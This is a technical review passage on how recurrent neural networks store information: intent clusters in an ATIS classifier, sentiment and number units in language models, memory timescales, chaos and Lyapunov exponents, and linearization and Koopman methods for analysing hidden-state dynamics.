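For the 2026 study, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained a 64-unit GRU on ATIS, a set of real enquiries about air travel. Almost 74% of the enquiries have the intent "flight". The analysis covers the 16 of the dataset's 26 intents that occur in both the training and test sets. The GRU correctly classified 93.7% of the test enquiries with these intents, but most of this success came from the common ones. The hidden states for common intents formed large, distinct clusters, while those for most of the rare intents merged into one dense region.

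Nine principal components accounted for 95% of the variance, whereas a regular simplex with 16 corners has 15 dimensions. Part of this gap comes from PCA giving more weight to common intents. If every test enquiry ended at the corner for its intent in a perfect simplex, and the intents were equally common, reaching 95% would take all 15 dimensions. At the frequencies in the ATIS test set, where 632 of 888 enquiries are about flights, it would take only 11, because the rarest corners contribute little variance. The imbalance in the test set could therefore account for four of the six missing dimensions even if the network had learned a perfect simplex. Giving each intent equal weight in the PCA would remove this effect.

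The study also measured how well the true examples of each intent separated from the other examples, and how closely the intent's readout pointed towards the centre of its true examples. The table shows some of the results. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the network finds most examples of an intent and rarely assigns that intent to other examples.

| Intent | Training examples | Test examples | F1 | Silhouette | Readout cosine |
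|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| airfare | 423 | 48 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | −0.13 | 0.91 |
| quantity | 51 | 3 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| flight and airfare | 21 | 12 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| capacity | 16 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.38 |

Common intents such as "flight" had separate clusters and well-aligned readouts, while "meal" had neither. The intent "flight number" formed a fairly distinct cluster, but its readout was poorly aligned with it, and the network identified only two of its eight test examples. The states for "aircraft" were mixed up with those of other intents, but a well-aligned readout still identified most of them. More training of the readout alone might therefore help with "flight number", but for "meal" the recurrent part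 of the network would also have to change.

These patterns come from a single network and some very small test sets. The study also groups "flight time", which has just one test example, with "aircraft". Rarity does not fully explain the failures, since "capacity" had less than a third as many training examples as "quantity" but did much better. One could test the explanation for "flight number" by turning its readout towards the centre of its training examples and checking whether the network then finds more of the test examples.

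The combined intent "flight and airfare" shows how the choice of labels affects the geometry. Softmax treats it as a separate class that competes with "flight" and "airfare", so the network has to learn a new corner from 21 examples. If "flight" and "airfare" were independent labels, as in emotion detection, an enquiry about both could go to the corner of a square that represents both labels, and the network could use what it had learned from thousands of enquiries about either.

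Imbalance can also affect the readouts directly. In the simplified model that Fang and colleagues analysed, the readouts of rare classes move closer together as the imbalance grows, and above a certain ratio they become identical. They called this minority collapse and confirmed it in image classifiers with seven common and three rare classes. The ATIS training set has 611 enquiries about flights for every enquiry about meals, so the same could happen in networks trained on it. Detecting it would require comparing the readouts of rare intents with each other, but Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues compared each readout with its own cluster. They also stopped training early, whereas the theory concerns networks trained until the loss is close to its minimum.

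## Networks trained to predict the next word

The attractor manifolds in the previous sections come from classifiers. Much less is known about attractors in language models, because researchers have mostly studied the hidden states of these models one unit at a time.

### Why a running total is not enough

To predict "are" rather than "is" after "The keys to the old cabinet in my grandmother's kitchen", a network must have stored the fact that the subject is plural, even though three singular nouns came later. To predict a verb at all, it needs some record of the sentence's structure. The topic of the page affects whether "rusty" or "encrypted" is likely to come up soon, and the last word or two rule out most of the vocabulary.

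A running total works only for tracking the topic, because every word can add a little evidence about it, in any order. Whether the subject is singular or plural is a single piece of information. The network has to store it at one word, keep it unchanged through the nouns that follow, and discard it after the verb.

For next-word prediction, the $N-1$ rule gives only an upper bound on the number of dimensions, and one too high to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the softmax output depends on 49,999 differences between scores, but a typical network of this kind has only several hundred units per layer. Even this bound is an inference, because Aitken and colleagues tested the rule only on classifiers. Related words could reduce the number of dimensions needed, much as ordered star ratings need fewer than unrelated topics. The bound also covers only what the readout uses at one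 position. Right after "The keys to the", the plural subject hardly affects the next word, but the state must still contain it so that the network can predict the verb later.

A language model could still have a low-dimensional attractor in part of its state. A few slow modes might store topic or sentiment while hundreds of faster ones handle syntax and recent words.

### A sentiment unit in a review model

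Knowing whether a reviewer is pleased helps predict the rest of the review, so a language model might learn to track sentiment without any labels. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model, an LSTM variant with 4,096 units, read and predicted text one byte (roughly one character) at a time.

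They then ran the trained model on labelled reviews and fitted linear classifiers to the contents of its cell after the last byte. On IMDB, the final values of one unit formed two clearly separate groups. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Both figures are higher than the 91.59% of the best IMDB network that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained on labels, though the language model had learned from far more text. When Radford and colleagues held the unit at 1 during text generation, the model produced favourable reviews, and when they held it at −1, it produced mostly unfavourable ones.

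This resembles a line attractor, but Radford and colleagues measured a single unit, not the modes of the whole state. The unit could hold its value through its own forget gate, or other units could keep refreshing it.

It is also unclear how long the unit's memory lasts. Radford and colleagues describe its value as an estimate of local sentiment, and suspect that their model relies mostly on the last few sentences of a document. A unit with a time constant of 300 bytes, or about 60 words, would behave like this, because it would keep only 5% of a word's contribution after another 180 words. Training may have favoured such a short memory, since it used stretches of 256 bytes, or about 50 words. The model carried its state from one stretch to the next, but gradients would not have passed back across the boundary.

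*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that this unit has minimal impact on the network's ability to detect and label sentiment. This is compatible with the unit's 92.30% accuracy if other units carry much of the same information. The accuracy shows that the unit is nearly sufficient for a classifier, but not that the other 4,095 units contain little about sentiment. Both results could come from a line attractor that involves many units and overlaps strongly with this one. This unit would then reveal the position along the line, and the other units would still encode that position if it were missing.

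### How long single units remember

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, measured the memory of individual units with a method from neuroscience. They gave a network the second part of a long sentence twice, once after its real first part and once after a first part taken from elsewhere. Because the second part is the same both times, any difference in a unit's activity during it must come from the earlier context. The more slowly this difference fades, the longer the unit retains that context.

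Chien and colleagues' main network was a word-level LSTM trained on Wikipedia, with two layers of 650 units and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. The test used 77 sentences from an English translation of *Anna Karenina*, with 30 random replacements for the first part. For each unit in the second layer, they calculated how many words it took for the difference to fall by about half. It took less than 3 words in roughly 70% of the 635 units they could analyse, and more than 7 in only 13%. If the decay is exponential, a half-life of 7 words corresponds to a time constant of about 10 tokens, which is a hundredth of the time constant of the slowest mode in the Yelp sentiment LSTM.

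These half-lives are again for single units, and a short half-life in most units does not exclude a slow mode. Suppose that 80% of the difference in a unit comes from fast modes and 20% from a mode with a time constant of 1,000 tokens. The difference will halve within a few words, so the unit will have a short half-life even though a fifth of the difference remains. If hundreds of units each have a small share in the slow mode, the layer can store a quantity for a long time. Chien and colleagues did find units that still showed a large difference after 20 shared words, but their measurement covered only 25 words. A 1,000-token mode loses just 2.5% of its activity over that span, so they could not have determined such a long time constant.

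They also compared entire layers by correlating the cell contents under the two contexts. The correlation rose more slowly in the second layer than in the first, so the second layer retained the context for longer. This comparison includes every unit in a layer but combines all the layer's modes into one number per word.

Most units retained almost no information about the context when it ended with a full stop instead of a comma and "and". A line attractor that stores the topic of a page should persist across a full stop. But the Wikipedia test set that goes with this LSTM consists of unrelated sentences. If the training text did too, remembering the previous sentence would not have helped the network predict the next word, and this loss of information reflects its training data more than a general property of language models.

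Chien and colleagues also shuffled the words of the context instead of replacing them. Most units had similar timescales in both cases, which they take as a sign that the memory depends largely on which words occurred and less on their order. That conclusion would favour integration, but similar timescales do not establish it. A perfect running total is the same after shuffling, so there would be no difference to fade. Testing the conclusion requires knowing how large the difference was, and the timescale measures only how fast it fades.

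Chien and colleagues called ten units "integrators" because they had long timescales and typical connections, but did not show that these units add anything up. Removing them harmed predictions less overall than removing ten random units, but slightly more at the last word of a sentence. Removing nine "controller" units, which have strong connections to one another's gates, lowered the probability of the correct next word much more than removing random units. A GRU and a smaller LSTM also had few units with long timescales, but those units did not have more strong connections than others.

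### Number units and syntax units

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) had already studied grammar in the Wikipedia LSTM. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, they found that two units largely carry the information a verb needs to agree with a distant subject, one for singular subjects and the other for plural ones. Other units, which track the structure of the sentence, partly control these two. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reported that the activity of one of these structure-tracking units followed the link between the main subject and its verb in various types of sentence. Such a unit could control when the singular and plural units store and release their information.

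Lakretz and colleagues studied single units rather than modes, but their result suggests a different type of memory from the line attractor in sentiment classifiers. Suppose the forget gate of a unit that stores grammatical number stays at 0.99 for the six words between subject and verb, then drops to 0.1. The unit keeps 94% of its value up to the verb, then loses nine-tenths of what is left in one step. No single time constant describes this pattern. The average gate value over the seven words is 0.86, which would suggest a steady decay with a time constant of 7 tokens. The eigenvalue depends on the state of the syntax units, so a recurrent Jacobian at a resting state might not reveal how the network stores number while it reads a sentence.

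This may be why Chien and colleagues measured a timescale of only about 3 words for the number units, compared with 7 for the syntax unit. Their shared words started after a comma and "and", where a new clause often begins and the number of the old subject no longer matters. The syntax unit also had more strong connections to the gates of other units than any other unit in the layer, which is consistent with it controlling them.

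### A spread of time constants

Modeling language may require a wide range of time constants instead of a few slow modes. Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, start from the earlier finding that the mutual information between two words, a measure of how well one predicts the other, falls roughly as a power $t^{-d}$ of the distance $t$ between them. Over long distances, a power law falls much more slowly than an exponential. For example, $(1+t)^{-0.56}$ falls to 26% of its initial value at 10 tokens, 7.5% at 100 and 2.1% at 1,000. An exponential that also falls to 26% at 10 tokens is below 0.0002% at 100.

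A mixture of exponentials can follow a power law, however. If the time constants $T$ of the units have the density

$$P(T) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(d)}\,T^{-d-1}e^{-1/T},$$

known as an inverse gamma distribution, then their average decay is exactly

$$\int_0^\infty P(T)\,e^{-t/T}\,dT = (1+t)^{-d}.$$

The step from mutual information to network activity is less rigorous than this mathematics. When two quantities are weakly correlated, their mutual information is roughly proportional to the square of their correlation, so the best exponent for a network's memory may differ from the one measured in text.

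To test the idea, Mahto and colleagues estimated a time constant for each unit of an LSTM from its average forget gate value $\bar f$, using $T = -1/\ln \bar f$. In a network trained on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, more than 90% of the time constants were below 10 words and none exceeded 150. An inverse gamma distribution with $d = 1.4$ fitted them best. As a control, they generated artificial text with the same word-pair frequencies as the original but without longer dependencies. In a network trained on this text, the time constants clustered around half a word. The longer time constants therefore come from the structure of real text rather than the architecture.

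They then fixed the middle layer's gate biases in advance so that its time constants followed an inverse gamma distribution with $d = 0.56$, which has many more long values than the network had learned. The table compares the perplexity of the two networks on Penn Treebank test text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so a model with a perplexity of 60 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 60 equally likely words.

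| Occurrences of the word in training | Learned time constants | Imposed time constants |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | 6.82 | 6.84 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 27.77 | 27.14 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 184.19 | 176.11 |
| Fewer than 100 | 2,252.50 | 2,100.89 |
| All words | 61.40 | 59.69 |

The overall gain of 2.8% comes mainly from rarer words, which tend to depend more on the topic. Switching off groups of 50 units showed a similar pattern. Removing units with time constants of 20 to 300 words did the most damage to predictions of rare words, while removing the fastest units mostly affected very common ones. Networks seem to miss some useful long-term memory in ordinary training, perhaps because most training sequences were only 70 words long.

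The imposed distribution has no gap between slow and fast units. A layer of 1,150 units should, by the formula, have about 140 with time constants between 20 and 100 words, 70 between 100 and 1,000, and 27 above 1,000. The Yelp sentiment LSTM, by contrast, had one mode that lasted about ten times as long as any other. A low-dimensional attractor requires a gap like this, because without one the number of slow dimensions depends on the length of text considered.

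The forget gates cannot show whether a language model has such a gap, because Mahto and colleagues also measured single units. Their formula leaves out the connections between units, which can create slow modes from fast units. For example, take two units with the recurrent Jacobian

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.49 \\ 0.49 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each unit keeps half of its own value per token, so alone it would have a time constant of 1.4 tokens. But the eigenvalues of $J$ are 0.99 and 0.01, so activity that the two units share lasts about 100 tokens, while a difference between them disappears almost at once. A researcher using a map of forget gates would classify both units as fast and miss the slow mode.

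### Chaos without input

Some trained language models do not settle into a fixed state when their input stops. Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, trained a 228-unit LSTM on the Penn Treebank, set its input to zero and started it from two states that differed by at most $10^{-7}$ in each component. The two paths stayed close at first, then separated and remained irregular for the rest of the 1,600 steps shown, which is chaotic behavior. A chaotic network has no fixed points where it can settle and keep a stored value.

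By contrast, when the same LSTM read real text, two states that started far apart became almost the same after about 70 words. Each word changes the state and therefore the recurrent Jacobian, so the words determine whether differences grow. For example, in a tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 1.5, a small difference grows by half in one step if the unit's total input is near 0. If a word brings the total input to 2, the difference shrinks to about a tenth of its size. But in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' theory of random gated networks, a constant input can also cause chaos.

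The convergence also limits how much this LSTM could store over long spans. If "almost the same" means that 1% of the initial difference remains after 70 words, the slowest decay has a time constant of about 15 words. A mode with a time constant of 1,000 words would still retain 93% of the difference. However, Laurent and von Brecht plotted only one unit of one network, so a slow mode that barely involves this unit would not be visible.

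To find out whether language modelling requires complicated dynamics, they designed a network with the update

$$h_t = \theta_t \cdot \tanh(h_{t-1}) + \eta_t \cdot \tanh(W x_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ and $\eta_t$ are gates. Without input, the second term is zero and the first always shrinks the state, so every state ends up at zero. The network therefore has no line of true fixed points and no chaos. It still reached a perplexity of 106.3 on the Penn Treebank, compared with 105.1 for an LSTM with the same number of parameters. Neither chaos nor an exact attractor other than zero is needed to get close to an LSTM on this task.

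Unusually, each unit in a layer of this network is also a mode of that layer, because the layer's recurrent Jacobian at the zero state is a diagonal matrix of gate values. Laurent and von Brecht gave a trained two-layer version 1,000 words of text and then set the input to zero. The ten slowest units in its first layer retained information for 10 to 20 steps, and the ten slowest in its second layer for about 100. Slow decay towards a single fixed point can therefore provide a fairly long memory without a more complex attractor.

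Other trained networks were not chaotic. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, trained a vanilla RNN and an LSTM to predict the words of *Anna Karenina*. They ran each network from about 15,000 random states with zero input, and every run settled at a single fixed point. They also reproduced the chaos reported in earlier studies by using the weights from those studies, so the results seem to differ because training produced different weights. Their LSTM differed from Laurent and von Brecht's in size and training text.

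A network that eventually settles at a single point may still have a line of points along which its state moves slowly. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou ran the networks for thousands of steps before checking where they settled. After 10,000 steps, even a mode with a time constant of 1,000 tokens retains less than 0.005% of its activity. A search for slow points might find structure that such long runs miss, as in Sussillo and Barak's averaging network.

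Vakilipourtakalou and Mou also had the networks generate text by feeding the most probable next word back in as input at each step. Every run ended in a repeating cycle. After 40 passes through the training data, the average cycle was 101 words long in the vanilla RNN and 4,018 in the LSTM. These cycles are attractors of the network combined with the rule that picks the next word, so they are weak evidence of how the hidden state stores a topic. Transformers, which process the whole preceding text again instead of summarising it in a recurrent state, can also get stuck in loops. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) found that loops in two families of transformers become harder to leave the longer they last, up to a limit, and attributed this trapping to the text already generated.

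### Testing for chaos with Lyapunov exponents

Whether a network is chaotic while it reads text depends on its largest Lyapunov exponent, the growth rate that Wei and colleagues estimated in their sentiment LSTM. If $J_s$ is the recurrent Jacobian at token $s$, for the state and word at that point, then

$$\mu_{\max} = \lim_{t \to \infty} \frac{1}{t}\,\ln \frac{\lVert J_t J_{t-1} \cdots J_1 u \rVert}{\lVert u \rVert}$$

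for almost any initial difference $u$. A positive exponent means chaos, while a negative one means that two copies of the network that read the same text end up in the same state. At a fixed point, all the Jacobians are the same and $\mu_{\max}$ is $\ln|\lambda|$ for the largest eigenvalue. A 1,000-token memory there corresponds to an exponent of −0.001.

The exponent averages over tokens, so a network can be stable even if many words amplify differences. If half the words multiply a difference by 1.5 and the other half by 0.5, the exponent is $\tfrac12(\ln 1.5 + \ln 0.5) = -0.14$, and differences fade with a time constant of about 7 tokens. A network with $N$ units has $N$ exponents. To estimate them, one multiplies a set of perpendicular difference vectors by the Jacobian at each token, records how much they have stretched, and makes them perpendicular again. The estimates are the averages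 of the logarithms of each vector's stretching factors.

Vogt, Shlizerman and colleagues (2020), in *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs*, applied this method to 60 LSTMs with 512 units each, trained to predict the next character of *War and Peace*. The networks differed in learning rate and in dropout, which randomly switches units off during training. Networks whose largest exponent was closer to zero had lower loss on validation text. Vogt and colleagues describe larger exponents as closer to zero, which implies that the exponents were negative and so the networks were not chaotic while reading. They suggest that a slower mode lets training use longer dependencies, but say this remains to be verified. Learning rate and dropout could also affect the loss and the exponents separately.

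The estimates are less informative about long memory than about chaos. They cover only 100 characters, or about 20 words, averaged over ten passages. A mode with a time constant of 1,000 characters would lose only 10% of its activity in that time. More seriously, Vogt and colleagues differentiated the new hidden state with respect to the old hidden state alone, holding the cell's old contents fixed. In an LSTM, the forget gate carries the cell's contents directly to the next step, and their Jacobian omits this path. If a cell kept 99.9% of its value per step and the hidden state had no other influence on the next step, the true exponent would be −0.001, but their Jacobian would be zero. Exponents for the hidden state and cell together would better test whether the best language models have slow modes.

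Unlike the timescales of single units, Lyapunov exponents describe the whole network state. A largest exponent near zero shows only that some small difference between states persists. Several exponents near zero, with the rest clearly lower, would be better evidence of a low-dimensional memory. To learn what that memory contains, one would also need to know which words move the state along the directions with near-zero exponents.

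### Orbits that noise keeps going

Recurrent networks can also produce sequences in a way that fixed-point analysis would mostly miss. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained vanilla RNNs to imitate hidden Markov models. Such a model jumps at random among a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current hidden state. A crude model of text could use parts of speech as hidden states and words as symbols. The target models had two to five hidden states and three possible symbols. The RNNs received only random noise as input.

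Without noise, a trained network's activity always settled at a single fixed point, rather than at a separate attractor for each hidden state. With noise, the activity moved around a closed orbit whose size grew in proportion to the variance of the noise. In the simplest case, the orbit had two slow regions, each of which favoured a different symbol. The activity stayed in one region for a while and then crossed quickly to the other.

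Torre and colleagues traced the crossings to specific units. Two groups of units, about 70 in total, accumulated noise. Each group excited three "kick neurons", which stayed silent until their input passed a threshold and then pushed the state out of its slow region. When the researchers silenced the kick neurons or cut off the noise that reached them, the state stayed where it was. For target models in which every hidden state could follow every other, the networks combined several orbits of the same type.

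In this mechanism, groups of units still integrate noise, but each total lasts only until the next crossing. The slow regions also depend on the input, so a search for fixed points with zero input would find only the one resting point and miss the orbit and the crossings. The same could happen in a language model that relies on a steady stream of words, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting the single fixed points that Vakilipourtakalou and Mou found.

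Torre and colleagues did not train their networks on text, which limits the comparison with language models. Their networks had to turn noise into random jumps, whereas a language model only has to output probabilities. A separate procedure then draws the next word, so the model's hidden state does not need a source of randomness. The hidden state does need to move between contexts as the model reads, and it may do this through slow regions and fast crossings, but the study did not test that.

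### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies settles whether a recurrent language model stores topic or sentiment on a low-dimensional attractor. The 2025 study used noise as input, and Farid's 2026 study concerns transformers. The other studies of trained language models measured single units, the correlation between whole layers, or how the state changed over time. None of them both searched for slow points and examined the eigenvectors that show which words a slow mode stores.

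The review model that Radford and colleagues trained would be a good subject for such a search. If its sentiment unit belongs to a line attractor, the slowest right eigenvector at each slow point should overlap with that unit, and the left eigenvector should separate positive phrases from negative ones. The input would have to be a byte sequence that spells a phrase, since a single byte carries almost no information about sentiment. One should repeat the search with typical constant inputs, because zero input may be far from anything the model normally reads.

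A second check would use real text. One could shift the hidden state slightly along the proposed line midway through a review, run the model on the remaining words from both the original and shifted states, and measure how long the difference lasts. If it fades within a few dozen words, the model has at most a short-lived estimate of sentiment. If it lasts for hundreds of words while shifts in most other directions vanish, the model has a slow, low-dimensional memory, even if its hidden states as a whole spread over many dimensions.

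## Other ways to decompose the hidden state

Linearizing a network around its slow points describes single steps much better than whole reviews. To measure this in the Yelp LSTM, Maheswaranathan and colleagues predicted each next state with the linear rule at the nearest slow point and calculated the relative error

$$\frac{\lVert h_{t+1} - h^{\text{lin}}_{t+1}\rVert}{\lVert h_{t+1}\rVert},$$

which was around 10% on many test examples. They restarted the linear rule from the network's true state at every token. When they let it run on its own predictions, the errors accumulated until the two trajectories diverged. This build-up probably explains why the linear copy of the LSTM classified reviews so poorly.

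Errors accumulate because the slow modes that store sentiment also store mistakes. If every step adds an error $\varepsilon$ to a mode with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the total after $T$ steps is

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\lambda^T}{1-\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ the accumulated error never exceeds $2\varepsilon$, but at $\lambda = 0.999$ it can reach $161\varepsilon$ after 175 words. If the errors have random signs, they partly cancel, and the total is typically about $12\varepsilon$. A linear model trained on the labels avoids this problem because its states don't have to match the LSTM's.

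The 10% figure is also hard to interpret because it compares the error with the length of the whole state rather than with the distance the state moves. If a typical word moved the state by 15% of its length, a rule that always predicted no movement would have an error of 15%.

### A linear system trained alongside the network

A switching linear dynamical system uses different linear rules in different parts of the state space. The researcher usually chooses the number of rules in advance, and each rule has its own matrices. Smith and colleagues instead take the rules from a recurrent network's Jacobians, so in principle every state can have its own rule. Their Jacobian switching linear dynamical system (JSLDS) has a separate state $a_t$, which it updates as follows.

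1. A small second network, the expansion network $E$, takes the previous state $a_{t-1}$ and proposes an expansion point, $e_t = E(a_{t-1})$.
2. The Jacobians of the recurrent network at $e_t$ give the local linear rule.
3. The JSLDS applies this rule to its own state:

$$a_t = e_t + J(e_t)\,(a_{t-1}-e_t) + J_{\text{inp}}(e_t)\,x_t.$$

4. The recurrent network processes the same input with its usual nonlinear update, $h_t = F(h_{t-1},x_t)$.

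Both systems produce outputs, and training adjusts the weights of the recurrent network and the expansion network together. The loss has four terms, and the last column gives their weights for a task of storing three binary values.

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Network loss | Wrong outputs from the recurrent network | 3 |
| JSLDS loss | Wrong outputs from the linear system | 1 |
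| $\sum_t \lVert e_t - F(e_t,0)\rVert^2$ | Expansion points that are not fixed | 100 |
| $\sum_t \lVert a_t - h_t\rVert^2$ | Differences between the two systems' states | 10 |

The large weight on the third term keeps the expansion points close to true fixed or slow points. It also makes the update in step 3 more accurate, because that update leaves out the drift $F(e_t,0)-e_t$.

After training, the expansion network supplies an expansion point for any state, replacing both the separate search and the rule of using the nearest slow point. A one-unit network, $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1})$, shows another way that rule can fail. Its fixed points are 0 and ±0.96, with eigenvalues of 2 at zero and 0.17 at the outer points. From a state of 0.45, the network moves to 0.72. Linearizing around zero, the nearest fixed point, predicts 0.90, while linearizing around 0.96 predicts 0.87, which is slightly closer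 to the actual value.

Neither fixed point gives a good prediction, so choosing between them can't fix the error. Training can still reduce the fourth loss term by changing the recurrent network. If the weight falls from 2 to 1.1, the outer fixed points move to ±0.50. From 0.45, the linear rule at 0.50 then predicts 0.459, and the network moves to 0.458. The approximation is now very accurate, but the network's dynamics have changed. The eigenvalue is now 1.1 at the middle fixed point, which repels more weakly than before, and 0.82 at the outer ones, which attract more weakly.

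### Lower error in a different network

Smith and colleagues compared the two approaches on two tasks: the three-bit memory task, with 100-unit GRUs, and a task that required adding up one of two noisy input streams, with 128-unit vanilla RNNs. They trained ten networks per method on each task. The standard method started every prediction from the true previous state, whereas the JSLDS ran on its own for whole trials of 25 steps. Despite this disadvantage, the JSLDS had a much lower mean relative error on both tasks.

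However, the two error figures come from different networks. The standard method linearized networks trained in the usual way, while the JSLDS approximated networks that were co-trained with it to be easy to approximate. Applying the standard method to the co-trained networks would show how much of the improvement comes from better expansion points and how much from dynamics that are easier to approximate.

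On the memory task, co-training changed the network's solution. An ordinary GRU had eight stable fixed points with saddles between them, as did Sussillo and Barak's network. The co-trained GRU had eight marginally stable points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, and a looser search found more marginally stable points between them. The same change occurred when Smith and colleagues started co-training from the weights of an ordinary GRU already trained on the task. An analysis of the co-trained network would therefore misdescribe how the original GRU stored its values.

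The summing task is closer to sentiment classification, and co-training made little difference to its solution. With or without co-training, the network stored the total in a mode with an eigenvalue of 1, and the left eigenvector selected the relevant stream. The method may therefore leave a line attractor largely unchanged, though this has to be checked for each network.

Smith and colleagues tested the method on the synthetic tasks and on recordings of 202 neurons from a monkey making reaching movements, but not on text. An average Yelp review is seven times as long as one of their synthetic trials, which gives errors much more time to build up.

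Negation would be a harder test than length, because negation in the Yelp GRU depends on the input Jacobian away from the line attractor. The JSLDS evaluates the input Jacobian at the expansion point, which should be a slow point. If all the slow points lie on the line, where "bad" always lowers the score, the JSLDS can't make "not bad" positive. Doing so would require either expansion points that are not slow or new slow points that co-training creates for negated phrases. Freezing a trained sentiment network and training only the expansion network would prevent new slow points from forming. The remaining error would show how well switching between linear rules describes the original network.

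### Fitting one matrix to many states

Koopman analysis looks for a single linear description that holds throughout the state space. It is based on a 1931 result by the mathematician Bernard Koopman. Take any function $g$ of the state, such as one unit's activity or its square. For a system without input, the Koopman operator $\mathcal{K}$ turns $g$ into the function that gives its value one step later:

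$$(\mathcal{K}g)(h) = g(F(h)).$$

This operator is linear even if $F$ is not, because adding two functions and then applying it gives the same result as applying it to each function and then adding. But it acts on an infinite-dimensional space of functions instead of on a state with a few hundred numbers.

Sometimes a few functions are enough. The system

$$u_{t+1} = 0.5\,u_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = 0.9\,v_t + u_t^2$$

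is nonlinear in $u$ and $v$. But if we also track $w = u^2$, then $w_{t+1} = 0.25\,w_t$ and $v_{t+1} = 0.9\,v_t + w_t$, so all three variables follow linear rules. The combination $v + 1.54\,u^2$ shrinks by 10% at every step, wherever the system starts. Such a function is called a Koopman eigenfunction, here with an eigenvalue of 0.9.

A trained network rarely comes with such a convenient set of functions, so researchers approximate the operator from data. Dynamic mode decomposition (DMD) does this by collecting observed states and finding the matrix $A$ that best predicts each state from the one before it:

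$$\min_A \sum_t \lVert h_{t+1} - A h_t\rVert^2, \qquad A = \Bigl(\sum_t h_{t+1}h_t^{\top}\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_t h_t h_t^{\top}\Bigr)^{-1}.$$

The eigenvectors of $A$ are the modes, and their eigenvalues give time constants in the same way as those of a Jacobian.

For example, suppose a network with two units passes through the states $(1,4)$, $(1,2)$, $(1,1)$ and $(2,0.5)$. The first unit stores sentiment perfectly and the second halves at each token, so the true eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5. The last token was "great", which added 1 to the first unit. The three transitions give

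$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 8 \\ 3.5 & 10.5 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 7 \\ 7 & 21 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -0.29 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The fit is exactly right for the second unit, but it gives the first an eigenvalue of 2 instead of 1, as if sentiment doubled with every token, because it includes the effect of "great" in the network's own dynamics. Leaving out the last transition or adding the word as a third predictor would give the correct matrix.

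More data would reduce this error but might not remove it. Positive reviews contain positive words throughout, and these tend to push the state further in the direction it has already moved. A matrix fitted to states alone will then overestimate how well the network retains sentiment, because the fit attributes the effect of the reviewer's consistency to the network's memory.

### Koopman modes in a sentiment classifier

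Naiman and Azencot (2023), in *An Operator Theoretic Approach for Analyzing Sequence Neural Networks*, applied a variant of DMD to a 256-unit GRU trained on IMDB reviews. They saved the states from 64 test reviews, each padded to 1,000 tokens, and expressed them in terms of their main directions of variation. They then fitted one matrix to predict each state from the previous one, without using the words as input.

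Four eigenvalues had an absolute value above 0.99. The table converts them into time constants.

| Eigenvalue | Time constant in tokens | Words that Naiman and Azencot associate with the mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | Positive |
| 0.9965 | 285 | Positive |
| 0.9942 ± 0.0035i (a pair) | 172 | Negative |

To link modes to words, they measured the size of the hidden state's component in each mode after every token. In their examples, the component grew in the two positive modes at "amazing" and "special", and in the negative pair at "mess", "waste" and "muddled". Another mode highlighted phrases such as "not bad", "terribly wrong" and "quite ok". When they used longer phrases such as "not very bad" and fitted a new matrix, different groups of modes highlighted single words, word pairs and word triples.

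Naiman and Azencot also compared the modes with lists of positive and negative words from a bag-of-words classifier. They counted a word as identified if the component in one chosen mode was at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, they identified 62.3% of the positive words and 74.0% of the negative ones. In a similar test on three architectures, the LSTM did best, with 76% and 83%, and the vanilla RNN did worst, with 62% and 55%.

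These percentages are hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for neutral words. The component in a slow mode stays large long after the word that raised it, so a neutral word that follows "amazing" may also exceed the threshold. If 60% of neutral words exceeded it, identifying 62% of positive words would mean very little. The signed change in the component at each word would be a better measure.

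### One line or four modes?

Naiman and Azencot conclude that the attracting manifold has more than one dimension, and that their four modes generalise the line attractor. The contrast with the earlier study is smaller than they suggest. Besides its slowest mode, the Yelp LSTM had two modes with time constants of 100 tokens. The evidence for its line attractor came from the positions of the network's slow points, whereas Naiman and Azencot counted eigenvalues of a fitted matrix.

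One of those eigenvalues could appear even in a network without a long memory. For example, the one-unit network $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + 1$ starts at 0 and soon settles at 2. Its eigenvalue is 0.5, so a disturbance fades within a few tokens. But most of its observed transitions go from about 2 to about 2, so fitting 100 steps without a constant term gives an eigenvalue of 1.003. Naiman and Azencot's equation also has no constant term, and padding adds many tokens during which the state may be at rest. The eigenvalue of 0.9999 could therefore partly reflect a resting state far from zero. Refitting the matrix with a constant term would test this.

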